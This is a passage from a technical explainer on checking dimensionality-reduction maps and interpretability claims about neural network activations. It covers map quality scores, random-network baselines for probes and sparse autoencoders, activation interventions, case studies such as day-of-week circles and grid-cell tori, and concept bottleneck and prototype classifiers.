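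In *The art of seeing the elephant in the room*, Lause, Berens and Kobak (2024) reproduced the result on the same three datasets. But both of the original scores concern distances, and 2D PCA unsurprisingly did best on them. The paper added four scores for neighbours and classes.

| Score | t-SNE and UMAP | 2D PCA and the elephant |
|---|---|---|
| Recall of 10 nearest neighbours | Above 15% | Below 5% |
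| Nearest-neighbour accuracy for cell type | Above 90% | Below 62% |
| Silhouette score | Higher by more than 0.3 | |
| AMI | Higher by more than 0.25 | |

The two teams largely agree on how many true neighbours the maps keep. Lause and colleagues found that every method kept fewer than 40% of them, which fits the Jaccard distances. Lause and colleagues interpret the figure differently because they compare it with the alternatives. In a dataset of 5,000 cells, a random arrangement would keep about 0.2% of the ten nearest neighbours. Neighbours on the map are also nearly always of the right type, so most of the false ones must have been close by in the original data.

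The class scores are partly circular, because the cell types came from clustering the same gene data. Chari and Pachter point out that common software also passes the same neighbour graph to the clustering and mapping algorithms, so their results are likely to agree. To test for this, Lause and colleagues simulated a dataset with known classes. Again, t-SNE and UMAP separated the classes, while PCA and the elephant did not. This answers the concern well, but it rests on a single simulation modelled on one of the three datasets.

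The silhouette result is weaker evidence. The silhouette score was much higher on the t-SNE and UMAP maps than in the gene data. Lause and colleagues suggest that distances in so many dimensions are uninformative and that a map may be better if it doesn't preserve them. They may be right, but Bergam and colleagues proved that t-SNE can draw the same strong clusters from data in which the clusters are much weaker. The silhouette score rises with separation on the map, so this exaggeration raises it too.

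Chari and Pachter showed that readers can't rely on these maps for the distances between cell types or the spread within them. The conclusion that the maps are as arbitrary as one that arranges cells in the shape of an elephant does not hold when the scores include how well a map preserves each cell's neighbours.

Both teams advise against using the two-dimensional coordinates in further calculations, but they disagree about exploration. Lause and colleagues recommend using the maps to suggest hypotheses, which researchers should then test in the full data. Chari and Pachter reply, in effect, that nobody knows in advance which features of the data a map will show, so the user is exploring the method and the data at once. Lause and colleagues' position seems more reasonable for activations as well, provided researchers actually do the testing.

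### High scores on bad maps

Stress is flawed because it depends on the size at which a map is drawn. If we draw a perfect map at twice the size, every error equals the true distance, so the stress is 1, the same as for a map with all the inputs on a single spot. Doubling the size of the map of six inputs raises its stress from 0.21 to 2.16, although a viewer would see the same picture.

The scale of a t-SNE or UMAP map has nothing to do with the units of the activations, so the remedy is to resize the map by the factor that makes the stress smallest. For the six inputs that factor is 0.79, and the stress falls to 0.145. *Class Angular Distortion Index for Dimensionality Reduction* (Gunaratne, Kobourov and Miller, 2026) lists this scale-normalised stress among the measures of global structure. The distance correlation and the neighbour scores don't depend on the scale.

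A single value can still be hard to interpret. In *Why Can't I See My Clusters?*, van der Hoorn, Arleo and Paulovich (2025) ask what a stress of 0.2 means, and there is no good answer without another map to compare it with. They also note that trustworthiness and continuity depend on $k$, and that it's unclear whether $k$ should match the perplexity or neighbour count used to produce the map.

Trustworthiness can be high even when most neighbours on a map are false. If every neighbour is false on a map of 10,000 inputs with $k = 10$, and the false neighbours' true ranks average 110, recall is 0 but trustworthiness is 0.99, because rank 110 is still close among 10,000 inputs. The PCA map of the three-unit layer, which hides feature 2, has a similar problem. With 800 inputs, about half the neighbours of each input have the wrong value for that feature, yet we estimate the map's trustworthiness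 at about 0.9. A label score would expose the problem, since guessing feature 2 from the map would be no better than chance, but only if someone had labelled the inputs by feature 2.

Machado, Behrisch and Telea (2025), in *Necessary but not Sufficient*, set out to fool the scores on purpose. An example from a talk by one of them, Telea (2025), in *What is a good projection*, uses a t-SNE map of human activity data and a second map trained to score well without being a good map:

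| Score | t-SNE map | Fooled map |
|---|---|---|
| Trustworthiness | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| Continuity | 0.99 | 0.97 |
| Neighbourhood hit (share of neighbours with the same label) | 0.94 | 0.87 |
| Jaccard similarity of neighbours | 0.37 | 0.13 |

Trustworthiness and continuity are nearly the same for the two maps, but the Jaccard score drops by almost two thirds from one to the other. Machado and colleagues found that some scores are harder than others to inflate with a poor map. Training a map to inflate one score often inflated related scores too, so reporting five that measure much the same thing adds little. Telea suggests grouping the 17 scores in that study by which ones rise and fall together, then picking one from each group.

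They conclude that a good score is necessary but not sufficient for a good map. However, it is necessary only if the score measures what the reader will use the map for. A t-SNE map with a poor distance correlation, for example, may still be fine for finding neighbours.

Label scores have a further problem, which is that a class need not be a cluster. A researcher who labels sentences by topic may find the topics scattered across the map because the layer organises sentences by length or by grammar. The label score will be low, and the map may be perfectly accurate. Van der Hoorn and colleagues offer a way to find out where the expected clusters went. Before drawing any map, they take the weighted neighbour graph that t-SNE or UMAP builds and calculate for each input

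$$\text{Precision}_i = \frac{\text{weight of the links to inputs with the same label}}{\text{weight of all its links}}$$

They pair this with recall, the share of same-label inputs that the input is linked to. If both are low, the classes are missing from the graph and no layout could recover them. If both are high but the map shows no clusters, the layout is the problem.

Even when the classes are real groups, a score may not suit their shape. Gunaratne and colleagues sampled points from five nested spheres. A UMAP map did best on the silhouette score, although it turned each sphere into a separate blob and lost the nesting. A random projection did best on another score, which represents each class by its centre, because the spheres all have the same centre. Their own score compares the angles formed at points in one class by pairs of points in another, before and after projection. The map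 that did best on it showed the nesting, but came from a method that optimises the same score. This score too becomes meaningless if the labels are unrelated to the data.

### Finding the points a map has misplaced

A single score for a whole map can miss severe distortion in one region. Sankaran and colleagues ran UMAP on two clusters, one ten times as wide as the other, and the clusters came out about the same size on the map. Their software draws an ellipse at each point to show how much the map has stretched or squeezed the data there, and the ellipses differed clearly between the clusters.

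Xia, Lee and Li (2024), in *Statistical method scDEED for detecting dubious 2D single-cell embeddings*, instead test each point against chance. The inputs to scDEED are the map and the data that went into it, usually the leading principal components. For each cell it makes two lists of distances, both measured on the map:

1. the distances to the half of the dataset that is nearest to the cell in the original data, in order of closeness there, and
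2. the distances to the half that is nearest on the map, in order of closeness on the map.

The cell's reliability score is the correlation between the two lists. If the map keeps the neighbours in order, the lists are identical and the score is 1. In the example with six inputs, A scores 1. For the misplaced C, the first list is 10, 11, 3 and the second is 2, 3, 10, so the score is −0.97.

To find out what reliability scores chance would produce, scDEED shuffles each gene's values among the cells and scores the shuffled data. Shuffling keeps each gene's overall range but destroys any relationship between cells. scDEED then labels a real cell "dubious" if its score is in the bottom 5% of the shuffled scores and "trustworthy" if it is in the top 5%. For a network, one would shuffle the values within each column of the activation matrix.

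Xia and colleagues applied scDEED to a published t-SNE map of 24,985 cells from *Hydra*, a small freshwater animal. The map used a perplexity of 40, and scDEED labelled 4.77% of the cells dubious. One type of neuron appeared in two separate clusters with almost the same gene activity, and one of these clusters consisted of dubious cells. Xia and colleagues then searched for the perplexity that gave the fewest dubious cells, which was 230. The share of dubious cells fell to 0.51%, and the two clusters merged.

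The gene activity is the convincing part of this result, because a low number of dubious cells is no longer independent evidence that the map is good once someone has chosen the perplexity to minimise that number. "Trustworthy" is also too strong a word for doing better than most shuffled data. scDEED usually compares the map with principal components, so it can't flag anything that PCA has already removed.

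Liu, Ma and Zhong (2024), in *Assessing and improving reliability of neighbor embedding methods*, look for places where the map jumps. PCA's formula can place any input, and nearby inputs always get nearby positions. t-SNE and UMAP only place the inputs they are given. Liu and colleagues fill in the rest by freezing the finished map, adding one new input $x$, and finding the best position for it:

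$$f(x) = \arg\min_y L(y; x)$$

$L$ is the part of the loss that involves the new point. As $x$ moves gradually from one cluster to another in the data, its best position on the map can jump across a gap.

A projection map can contain two kinds of jump. The first kind places inputs that lie between two overlapping groups firmly inside one group or the other, so the map shows less uncertainty than the data contains. The second kind breaks a smooth region into small false clusters at arbitrary places. A *perturbation score* detects the first kind by measuring how far a point moves on the map after a moderate change to its input. A *singularity score* detects the second by measuring how sensitive the point's position is to an extremely small change.

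One test of the perturbation score used a t-SNE map of ResNet-18's activations on photographs in ten categories. The network split its prediction between categories for some photographs, but t-SNE still placed many of these ambiguous photographs in well-separated clusters. Points with high perturbation scores tended to be the ambiguous photographs. Without the scores, a reader of the map would have concluded that the network keeps the categories further apart than it does.

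The singularity score helps users choose a perplexity. Low perplexities produced many high-scoring points, and Liu and colleagues recommend a perplexity at least as high as the one where the curve of these scores levels off.

The method assumes that adding or removing one input hardly moves the others on the map. Liu and colleagues checked this by deleting inputs from simulated and real datasets, and the rest of the map moved by about 3% to 7% of its overall size. This supports the assumption for ordinary inputs, but it doesn't cover cases like the one Bergam and colleagues reported, where adding a single point at the mean of the data made two clusters vanish from a t-SNE map.

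### Repeated runs and altered inputs

Maps can also differ from one random seed to the next. In *Visualizing Uncertainty in Non-linear Projections with Ensembles*, Nylund, Correll and Padilla (2026) measured this variation by running UMAP with its default settings on 31 datasets. They ran it 1,000 times on each dataset of fewer than 100,000 points and fewer times on larger ones. They then shifted, rotated and resized each map to fit the first as closely as possible, and measured the remaining difference (the Procrustes distance).

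The amount of variation differed greatly between datasets. For one set of points arranged in circles, the number of visible clusters changed from run to run, so two analysts using identical settings could have counted different numbers of clusters. Taking the median position of each point across all the aligned maps showed the clusters actually in the data.

The opposite case, a stable map that misleads, is more worrying. Nylund and colleagues also mapped points from a single three-dimensional bell curve, which has no clusters. UMAP gave nearly the same map every time, with dense and sparse patches that came from noise in the sample, so an analyst who reran it to check the patches would have become more confident in them.

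Repeating the run can't reveal this kind of error, because every run uses the same noisy sample. Nylund and colleagues therefore changed the data slightly before each run, by adding random noise or leaving out some points, and took the median of the results. Adding 1% or 5% noise made the false patches less prominent and had little effect on most quality scores. Larger changes made the maps worse at preserving neighbours, but often better at preserving the broad arrangement. The study was exploratory and covered only UMAP's default settings.

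Hasan, Jo and Fujiwara (2026), in *A Perturbation-Driven Framework for Sensitivity Analysis of Dimensionality Reduction*, made changes to the input the centre of their test. They altered five datasets in three ways:

- drawing a new sample from the existing points, with repeats allowed,
- duplicating a few outliers, and
- adding noise to every value.

They made each change ten times at each of several strengths and drew new maps with PCA, MDS, t-SNE and UMAP. They scored each new map against the altered data it came from, using trustworthiness, continuity and other measures, and plotted the scores against the strength of the change. The curves therefore show whether a method stays accurate when the data varies, not whether its maps stay the same.

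t-SNE generally had higher trustworthiness and continuity than UMAP, but it was not always steady. On a dataset of blood cells, its trustworthiness fell as duplicated outliers were added, and 2% more points were enough to blend one cell type into another on the map. On developing cells from the worm *C. elegans*, noise at a strength of 0.02 caused paths that had been distinct to run together near the centre.

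PCA gives the same map every time for the same data, but a small change in the data can distort the map. In the worm data, duplicating 1% of the cells, chosen mostly from the outliers, left only one of several developmental paths clearly visible on the PCA map. Among the cells whose scores varied most, continuity fell from 0.87 to 0.76 when the duplicates reached 10%. The same change improved the MDS map, perhaps because rare cells had previously had too little influence on it.

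In that comparison, MDS scored better than PCA on most measures on the unaltered data, yet several of the paths were easier to see on the PCA map. The scores measured neighbours and distances, not whether a person can pick out a path, which is relevant to all the scores in this section.

Hasan and colleagues set no threshold for acceptable change, because it depends on what the map is for. For a claim that a layer separates two groups of inputs, the useful test is whether the groups stay apart when the sample changes.

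### Agreement with the activations only

Every check above compares a map with the activations, with labels, or with other maps. None of them involves running the part of the network after the mapped layer. The exact drawing of the three emails was misleading about the spam filter, but it would still get perfect scores, with a recall of 1, a distance correlation of 1 and a stress of 0.

Displaying a unit that the output doesn't depend on also raises a map's scores, since the unit's values count towards the distances and neighbours like any others. A map of activations from a network with random weights can be as accurate and stable as one from a trained network.

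## Testing whether the network uses the structure a map shows

A map can show structure that comes from the input data rather than from anything the network does. Suppose a network predicts electricity demand from the temperature and the length of the day, and it only multiplies each input by a weight and adds the results. Over a year these inputs trace a loop, because the warmest weather comes some weeks after the longest day. A map of the network's first layer would therefore show a ring with the months in order, even though no part of the network computes the season. The ring could pass every check in the previous section, so passing them doesn't show that the network has learned about seasons.

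### Features of the activations and features of the model

The ring is a feature of the activations, meaning a pattern that helps describe how they are distributed. A feature of the model is a pattern that the model's later computation depends on. PCA, t-SNE, UMAP and ordinary sparse autoencoders (SAEs) use only the activations of a layer, so they do not select for features of the model.

The structure a map shows can differ from the structure the network uses, even when the network uses everything on the map. Suppose a layer encodes whether a text is in English or French and whether it is a question or a statement, and a map of its activations shows four clusters. The next layer might use language and sentence type separately, or it might respond to "French question" as a single category. The activations are the same in both cases, so the map is too. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) would tend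 to learn the four combinations in either case, because its training rewards using few dictionary items at a time, and each text then needs one item instead of two.

Layers also contain by-products of computation. For example, a network can approximate the square of a number with a weighted sum of ten ReLU units, each of which bends the curve at a different point. The next layer uses only that sum, so the other nine directions are left over from the calculation. Lampinen and colleagues point out that their network has only two outputs, an easy answer and a hard one, so all but two dimensions of its last hidden layer must be irrelevant to behaviour.

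One defense of maps is that a layer's activations contain the information the later layers need, so they are a sensible place to look. This is equally true of the raw units, which are hard to read. A better defense is that people often just want to know which concepts a network represents, and "French question" is informative even if the network stores language and sentence type separately. This seems right for exploration, but it means giving up the claim that the map shows how the network works. A third defense is that researchers should check whether a feature affects the output. They should, but the evidence then comes from outside the mapped layer, as the objection requires.

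Gradients are one way to include the later layers. The gradient of an output lists how much the output changes for a small increase in each unit. In the toy spam filter, the gradient of email A's score is (1, 1, 0), because the score is the sum of units 1 and 2. If we place all three emails by their position along that direction, B and C land on the same spot, although the exact map put them a distance of 3 apart. In a real network, the gradient differs from input to input and describes only small changes, so it can't replace a direct test.

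### Running the same analysis on a random network

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found places in its brain that seemed to predict the emotions in the pictures. The analysis had tested many places without correcting for the increased chance of finding a match by luck.

In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) produced a similar result with BERT, an early transformer language model. They gave it random weights, ran 300 sentences from film reviews through it, and averaged the activations of each sentence's tokens. Several PCA components of these averages correlated significantly with whether the review was positive or negative. A simple probe also predicted the sentiment better than chance on sentences it hadn't trained on.

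Some of the correlations could be due to chance. With a significance threshold of 0.05, about one in twenty unrelated components will appear significant, and the researchers looked at many components in many layers. Chance is a weaker explanation for the probe's result. A network with random weights still turns different words into different vectors, so the average activation probably reflects which words a sentence contains, and "awful" is more common in bad reviews. If so, the probe found real information that did not come from training.

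Méloux and colleagues propose a hypothesis test to filter out such findings:

1. Choose a number $T$ that measures how well the finding holds. For a probe this could be its accuracy. For a map, it could be the share of neighbours with the same label.
2. Calculate it for the trained network, which gives $T_{\text{obs}}$.
3. Give the same architecture random weights and repeat the whole analysis, including training the probe or drawing the map. Do this $B$ times.
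4. Calculate

$$\hat{p} = \frac{1 + \#\{b : T_b \ge T_{\text{obs}}\}}{B + 1}$$

where $T_b$ is the result for random network $b$ and $\#$ counts the random networks that did at least as well as the trained one. A small $\hat{p}$ means that random networks rarely match the finding. With 20 random networks, the smallest possible value is 1/21, or about 0.048, so the trained network has to beat all of them to pass at the usual threshold.

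The researchers first tried this on sentiment, with 1,000 sentences and 20 random networks. Probes on every layer of the trained BERT did much better than random guessing, but no layer was statistically distinguishable from the random networks. BERT may still have learned something about sentiment. Its margin over the random networks grew in the later layers, and with only 20 random networks, one that matches BERT is enough for a layer to fail the test.

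For parts of speech, such as nouns and verbs, the middle layers of BERT still passed, but the effect was much smaller than it had seemed. The other layers, which had looked successful when compared with a simple baseline, failed.

A third experiment predicted the latitude and longitude of places from the activations that their names produce in Pythia-160m, a small language model. For comparison, the researchers kept the trained token vectors and randomised only the layers after them. Because the token vectors already contain some geography, this is a stricter baseline than randomising the whole network, which would only test whether training mattered at all. Predictions from the fully trained model's final layers were still clearly better, which suggests that the later layers add spatial information.

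The control would identify the electricity ring as an artefact, because a network with random weights would show a ring too. Méloux and colleagues themselves call the removal of such artefacts "a very low bar", and the control would miss a by-product of training that the output doesn't depend on.

### Random baselines for sparse autoencoders

SAEs seem to offer more than a map does, because each dictionary item comes with a description in words. Researchers usually get this description from a language model, which reads the passages that activate the item most and describes what they have in common. A language model then uses the description to predict where else the item will be active. The item's automatic interpretability score measures how accurate these predictions are.

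*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) applied this procedure to Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights and to copies with random weights. In many settings, especially in the larger models, the random copies scored about as well as the trained models. Several other measures of SAE quality were also similar for the two. The scores fell to about chance only when the researchers replaced each token's vector in the trained model with fresh random noise, so that a word no longer had a consistent vector.

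Part of the reason may be that random layers preserve structure in text. Suppose each input vector $x$ is a combination of a few items from a large set, $x = Dz$, where the columns of $D$ are the items and $z$ is mostly zeros. Multiplying by a random weight matrix $W$ gives

$$Wx = (WD)z$$

Only the items have changed, so an SAE can still find a combination of a few items because $z$ is the same. Heap and colleagues also found signs that random networks make their inputs look sparser than they were, but did not determine which effect matters more.

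Commenters replying to the forum question *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE = dead salmon news?* blamed the scoring for this result. They argued that an SAE trained on a random network still learns items that respond to a single token, and that "activates on this token" is the easiest description to write and check. One commenter quoted a 2023 control in which the AI company Anthropic trained an SAE on a one-layer model with random weights. The SAE found many single-token items, but the researchers couldn't make much sense of the rest.

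Heap and colleagues' own data support this objection. They measured how many different tokens each item responds to. In trained models, the items responded to a wider range of tokens in later layers, as expected of more abstract features, while in random models they kept responding to only one or a few. The researchers' criticism is that an average score doesn't reveal this difference, not that SAEs find nothing more in trained models than in random ones.

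Other measures are better at telling trained networks from untrained ones. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) also found high description scores for a random version of the language model GPT-2, but the items learned from that version didn't reappear when training started from another seed. Some methods nearly pass the control. *The Signs Were Always There* (2026) searches for readable features in the raw dimensions of language models, without an SAE. None of the 175 features it looked for reached the threshold for discovery in untrained versions of Qwen and Gemma, and 11 did in an untrained version of Mistral.

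Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, randomised the SAE instead of the network. They first tested SAEs on artificial activations built from 3,200 known features, each a random direction in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time. When all features were equally common, a BatchTopK SAE, a popular type, explained about two thirds of the variance but recovered only three features. A TopK SAE recovered nearly all 3,200. When some features were much rarer than others, as in real text, TopK recovered 43% and the other three types tested recovered 7% to 9%, mainly the most common features.

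They then trained SAEs on real activations from the language model Gemma-2-2B, with parts of the SAE fixed at random values. In one version, every dictionary item was a fixed random direction. In another, the rule for when each item activates was random. In a third, "soft-frozen" version, training could change each item's direction, but its cosine similarity to the random starting direction had to stay at or above 0.8.

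The soft-frozen SAEs came close to fully trained ones. In one comparison, they explained 79% of the variance versus 85%, and their descriptions scored 0.88 versus 0.90. They did as well or better on a test of editing facts, such as making the model place Paris in Japan without changing its answer about which language Parisians speak.

Calling that baseline "random" is misleading, because its directions can still learn a great deal. Two random directions in a space with as many dimensions as a Gemma activation (2,304) typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.02. But a dictionary item that starts at a random direction $r$ may move to $0.8r + 0.6f$, where $f$ is some useful direction roughly perpendicular to $r$, and so reach a cosine similarity of 0.6 with $f$. The SAEs with fully random directions did clearly worse, explaining 58% of the variance and scoring about 0.6 on editing, compared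 with 0.73 for the fully trained SAE.

Even so, random directions shouldn't do that well if the scores measured only whether an SAE had found the network's own features. On one test of whether single items match concepts such as sentiment, random directions tied with trained ones at 0.70. Korznikov and colleagues point out that with tens of thousands of items, some will match a concept by chance. They present their results as a criticism of the scores, not of SAEs. Chanin (2026) audited a standard set of these scores in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* and recommended against using two of them. Most of the others were noisier than researchers had assumed.

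### Changing the activations

Interventions test directly whether a network uses a pattern, and PCA makes them easy. To move an input from coordinate $z$ to $z'$ along a component $v$, a researcher adds $(z' - z)v$ to its activation. t-SNE and UMAP provide no formula for turning a position on the map back into an activation. With those maps, a researcher can instead take two clusters, subtract the average activation of the first from that of the second, and add the difference to the activation of an input from the first.

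If the clusters differ by topic, the edit should change what the network outputs about the topic and nothing else. An edit in another direction should not have the same effect. *What Would Falsify It?* (2026), a paper on testing claims about how language models explain themselves, runs two such controls through the same procedure as the real edit. One uses a random direction that matches the overall spread of the activations. The other uses a direction fitted again after shuffling the labels in the training data, which tests whether the fitting procedure alone could produce the effect. The paper describes the shuffled control as stricter, and only that control separated real effects from spurious ones.

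A well-controlled edit can still miss a pattern that the network uses. Suppose the toy spam filter had a spare copy of unit 2 and added whichever copy was larger to the score. Setting one copy to zero would leave email A's score at 5, and a researcher might conclude that the unit doesn't matter, even though setting both to zero would cut the score to 2. Méloux and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Thomas McGrath and colleagues that found this "hydra effect" in language models. Removing a component that had seemed important didn't change the behaviour, because redundant pathways produced it too. Testing every combination of components would solve the problem, but a network with only 100 components has more than $10^{30}$ combinations.

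Edits can also make a pattern look important when the network never uses it. Méloux and colleagues attribute this finding to Aleksandar Makelov and colleagues, who showed in 2023 that editing part of an activation can switch on a normally dormant pathway. For example, a layer might have three units. Units 1 and 3 are 1 when a feature is present and 0 when it is absent, while unit 2 is always 0. The output is unit 3 plus twice unit 2, so it ignores unit 1.

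| | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature absent | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Feature present | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Absent, after the edit | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 1 |

On real inputs the output depends only on unit 3, yet the edit in the last row changes the output exactly as predicted. The edit takes an input without the feature and gives it the value that an input with the feature has along the diagonal between units 1 and 2. Unit 1 makes the feature perfectly readable along that diagonal, but the edit works because it pushes unit 2 to a value it never normally takes. Editing units 1 and 2 separately would reveal the mistake, since copying either one alone from the input with the feature changes nothing.

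Lampinen and colleagues raise two further problems. A strong edit can overwhelm the other causes of a behaviour, so that one mechanism among several looks like the only one. Researchers also usually use PCA, regression or clustering to choose what to edit, so they won't think to edit a feature that those methods missed, and PCA tends to miss hard features. An edit can therefore confirm that a pattern matters without showing that the researcher has found every pattern that does. They recommend describing the network's behaviour as completely as possible, to reveal any part that the known features don't explain.

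### A circle, a curve and a torus

The shape on a map sometimes survives further tests. *Not All Language Model Features Are Linear* (Engels, Liao and colleagues, 2024) found that several language models place the seven days of the week in order around a circle. The picture alone is weak evidence that the models use the circle. As an earlier section showed, PCA produces waves whenever similarity depends only on distance around a cycle, and neighbouring days might be similar just because people mention them together.

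So the researchers chose a task that could use a circle, answering questions such as which day comes two days after Monday. In the models Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, they moved the representation of the starting day to another day's position on the circle and replaced the rest of the activation with an average. If the models use the circle, the answer should shift to match the new day. When they made this change in the early layers, the answer shifted almost as reliably as when they swapped in the other day's whole activation. GPT-2 also has a circle of days but is very poor at these questions, so finding the circle in a model doesn't show that the model can calculate with it.

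In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a language model from Anthropic, places line breaks in fixed-width text. To do this, the model has to track the number of characters in the current line. The researchers averaged the activations for each count and applied PCA, and the averages formed a curve winding through about six dimensions. Again, a smooth curve is close to what one would expect from PCA whenever neighbouring counts have similar activations.

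They tested whether the model uses the curve by editing its activations. Removing those six dimensions mainly damaged the model's predictions of line breaks, and replacing one count with another changed where it predicted the break. They also found that certain attention heads rotate the curve for the current count so that it lines up with a similar curve for the line's width when the line is nearly full. Finally, they used what they had learned to construct misleading text. Adding characters such as "@@", which have a special meaning in some computer files, disrupted the count and therefore the line break predictions. This is impressive because a description that merely fitted the activations would be unlikely to predict which inputs cause such errors.

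The third case concerns grid cells in rats' brains. Each of these neurons fires when the animal is at any of many regularly spaced points on the floor. Because the pattern repeats in two directions, theorists had predicted that the joint activity of many grid cells would also wrap around in two directions, like a video game in which a character who leaves one side of the screen reappears on the other. A surface that wraps around this way is a torus, the shape of a ring doughnut.

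Perich (2026), in *Dimensionality—neuroscience's red herring?*, describes how researchers found a torus in the activity of hundreds of grid cells. PCA showed that the activity occupied about six dimensions, and UMAP revealed the torus within them. The activity's position on the torus accurately indicated where the animal was.

*Toroidal topology of population activity in grid cells* (Gardner, Hermansen and colleagues, 2022) also used a topological method called persistent cohomology, so its conclusion did not rest on the UMAP picture. The method connects points that lie within some distance of one another, gradually increases that distance, and records which holes last longest. A torus has two independent loops and one enclosed cavity, and the longest-lasting holes in the data matched these. To see whether chance could produce them, the researchers shifted each cell's activity in time by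 a random amount. This kept each cell's firing pattern but broke its coordination with the others, and the holes no longer lasted as long.

The torus also persisted while the rats slept, when they weren't moving through a room that could impose the shape on their neurons. This rules out the explanation that applied to the electricity ring. But the researchers recorded the cells without editing their activity, so the evidence that the rest of the brain uses the torus is less direct than in the two language-model studies.

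### When the activations show nothing

In these three cases, the shape was obviously related to the task. Lampinen and colleagues use an example from cryptography to show that the relation need not be obvious. Homomorphic encryption lets a computer calculate with encrypted numbers without decrypting them.

A simple encryption scheme that supports only addition encrypts a number by adding a secret random number and keeping the last two digits. With the secret numbers 58 and 79, 3 becomes 61 and 4 becomes 83. The encrypted numbers add up to 144, which becomes 44. The secret numbers add up to 137, which becomes 37, and subtracting that from 44 gives the right answer, 7. If every number gets a fresh secret, the encrypted values are random, and no map or probe could recover anything about the original numbers from them alone. The calculation still depends on these values, since changing the 44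 to 45 would change the answer to 8.

Fully homomorphic encryption schemes can carry out any calculation built from additions and multiplications while keeping every intermediate step encrypted. A system could therefore compute reliably with features that have no readable form anywhere in its activations. Such schemes are generally too slow for many practical uses. Lampinen and colleagues don't suggest that trained networks work like this, and they think similar practical limits may push both brains and artificial networks towards representations that are closer to what they compute.

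## Classifiers with built-in concepts and prototypes

A designer can make a network compute with readable features from the start, instead of searching for them after training. Two well-known designs do this for image classifiers. A concept bottleneck model predicts named concepts, such as wing colour, and uses them to predict the class. A prototype network compares parts of an image with parts of training images and adds up the similarities.

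### Predicting concepts first

Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, revived an idea from 2009 that had lost out to more accurate end-to-end networks. They take a standard network, resize one layer so that it has one unit per concept, and train each unit to predict its concept. Information about the image can reach the answer only through that layer:

$$\hat{c} = g(x), \qquad \hat{y} = f(\hat{c})$$

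Here $g$ is the part of the network that turns the image $x$ into concept values $\hat{c}$, and $f$ is the part that turns those values into a label $\hat{y}$. Every training image needs labels for its concepts, $c$, as well as the right answer, $y$. There are therefore two losses, $L_C$ for errors in the concepts and $L_Y$ for errors in the answer, and Koh and colleagues compare three ways of using them:

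- **Joint training** adjusts $f$ and $g$ together to minimise $L_Y + \lambda L_C$, where the designer chooses $\lambda$. If $\lambda$ is zero, the result is an ordinary network.
- **Sequential training** first trains $g$ on the concepts alone, then trains $f$ on the values that $g$ predicts.
- **Independent training** also trains $g$ on the concepts alone, but trains $f$ on the true concept values.

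Only joint training lets the answers influence what the concept units compute.

The researchers tried all three on two tasks. One was to grade arthritis in 36,369 knee x-rays, using ten concepts such as bone spurs and a narrow joint space. The other was to identify 200 bird species in 11,788 photographs, using 112 concepts. The x-ray errors below are root mean square errors on a scale from 0 to 3.

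| Model | X-ray error | Birds misclassified |
|---|---|---|
| Joint | 0.418 | 19.9% |
| Sequential | 0.418 | 24.3% |
| Independent | 0.435 | 24.0% |
| Ordinary network | 0.441 | 17.5% |

The bottleneck did not make predictions less accurate on the x-rays, perhaps because radiologists use the same ten concepts to assign the grade. On the birds, it lowered accuracy by between 2 and 7 percentage points. Koh and colleagues also trained linear probes to find the bird concepts in the ordinary network. The probes were wrong 9% of the time, compared with about 3% for the bottleneck models.

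### Three concepts and two species

For the birds, $f$ is a single linear layer, so each species' score is a weighted sum of concept values plus a constant. Suppose a small model of this kind distinguishes northern cardinals from scarlet tanagers. Both birds are mostly red, but only the tanager has black wings and only the cardinal has a crest. Its input is a photograph of a tanager with its wings in shadow.

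| Concept | Predicted value | Cardinal weight | Contribution | Tanager weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red body | 0.9 | 2 | 1.8 | 2 | 1.8 |
| Black wings | 0.3 | −3 | −0.9 | 4 | 1.2 |
| Crest | 0.5 | 4 | 2.0 | −3 | −1.5 |
| Constant | | | −1.0 | | −1.0 |
| **Score** | | | **1.9** | | **0.5** |

The model answers "cardinal", and the table gives the whole reason. The contributions add up to exactly 1.9 and 0.5 because adding them is how the model computes the scores. An explanation of this kind has no approximation error, unlike the rewriting that a sparse autoencoder does. (Madsen and colleagues build a similar layer into a language model, which the next section describes.)

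But the table covers only $f$. It doesn't show why the black wings unit was 0.3, since $g$ is an ordinary deep network. And if $f$ is nonlinear, as it was in the x-ray model, the output is no longer a simple sum of contributions.

A user who can see the black wings can change 0.3 to 1. That concept's contributions become −3 and 4, and the scores become −0.2 for the cardinal and 3.3 for the tanager. The model now gives the right answer, even though the crest value is still wrong.

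Koh and colleagues simulated such corrections by filling in the true concept values from the dataset. On the x-rays, correcting two of the ten concepts cut the error from over 0.4 to about 0.3. The concept units in the joint and sequential bird models output unbounded scores, so no number obviously means "yes". The researchers used the 95th percentile of the unit's training values for "yes" and the 5th for "no". Accuracy improved substantially, but only after they corrected several groups of concepts.

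The researchers acknowledge that these results are optimistic, because a real user would sometimes get a concept wrong. They also found that replacing the predicted concepts with the true ones made the x-ray answers slightly worse when they set $\lambda$ to only 0.01, which gave the concepts little weight in joint training.

### Comparing an image with remembered parts

Prototype networks don't need concept labels, which are expensive. The best known is ProtoPNet, which Chen, Li and colleagues (2018) introduced in *This Looks Like That*. It classifies a photograph of a bird in three steps.

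1. **Patch features.** A standard image network turns the photograph into a 7 × 7 grid of vectors, each representing one patch of the image.
2. **Similarity to prototypes.** The model has ten prototypes for each species, which are vectors of the same length as the patch vectors. For each prototype $p$, it finds the closest patch vector $z$ and computes the similarity

$$s = \log \frac{\lVert z - p \rVert^2 + 1}{\lVert z - p \rVert^2 + \epsilon}$$

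where $\epsilon$ is a small constant. If $\epsilon$ is 0.0001, a perfect match scores 9.2 and a patch at a distance of 1 scores 0.7.

3. **Weighted vote.** The score for each species is a weighted sum of the similarities.

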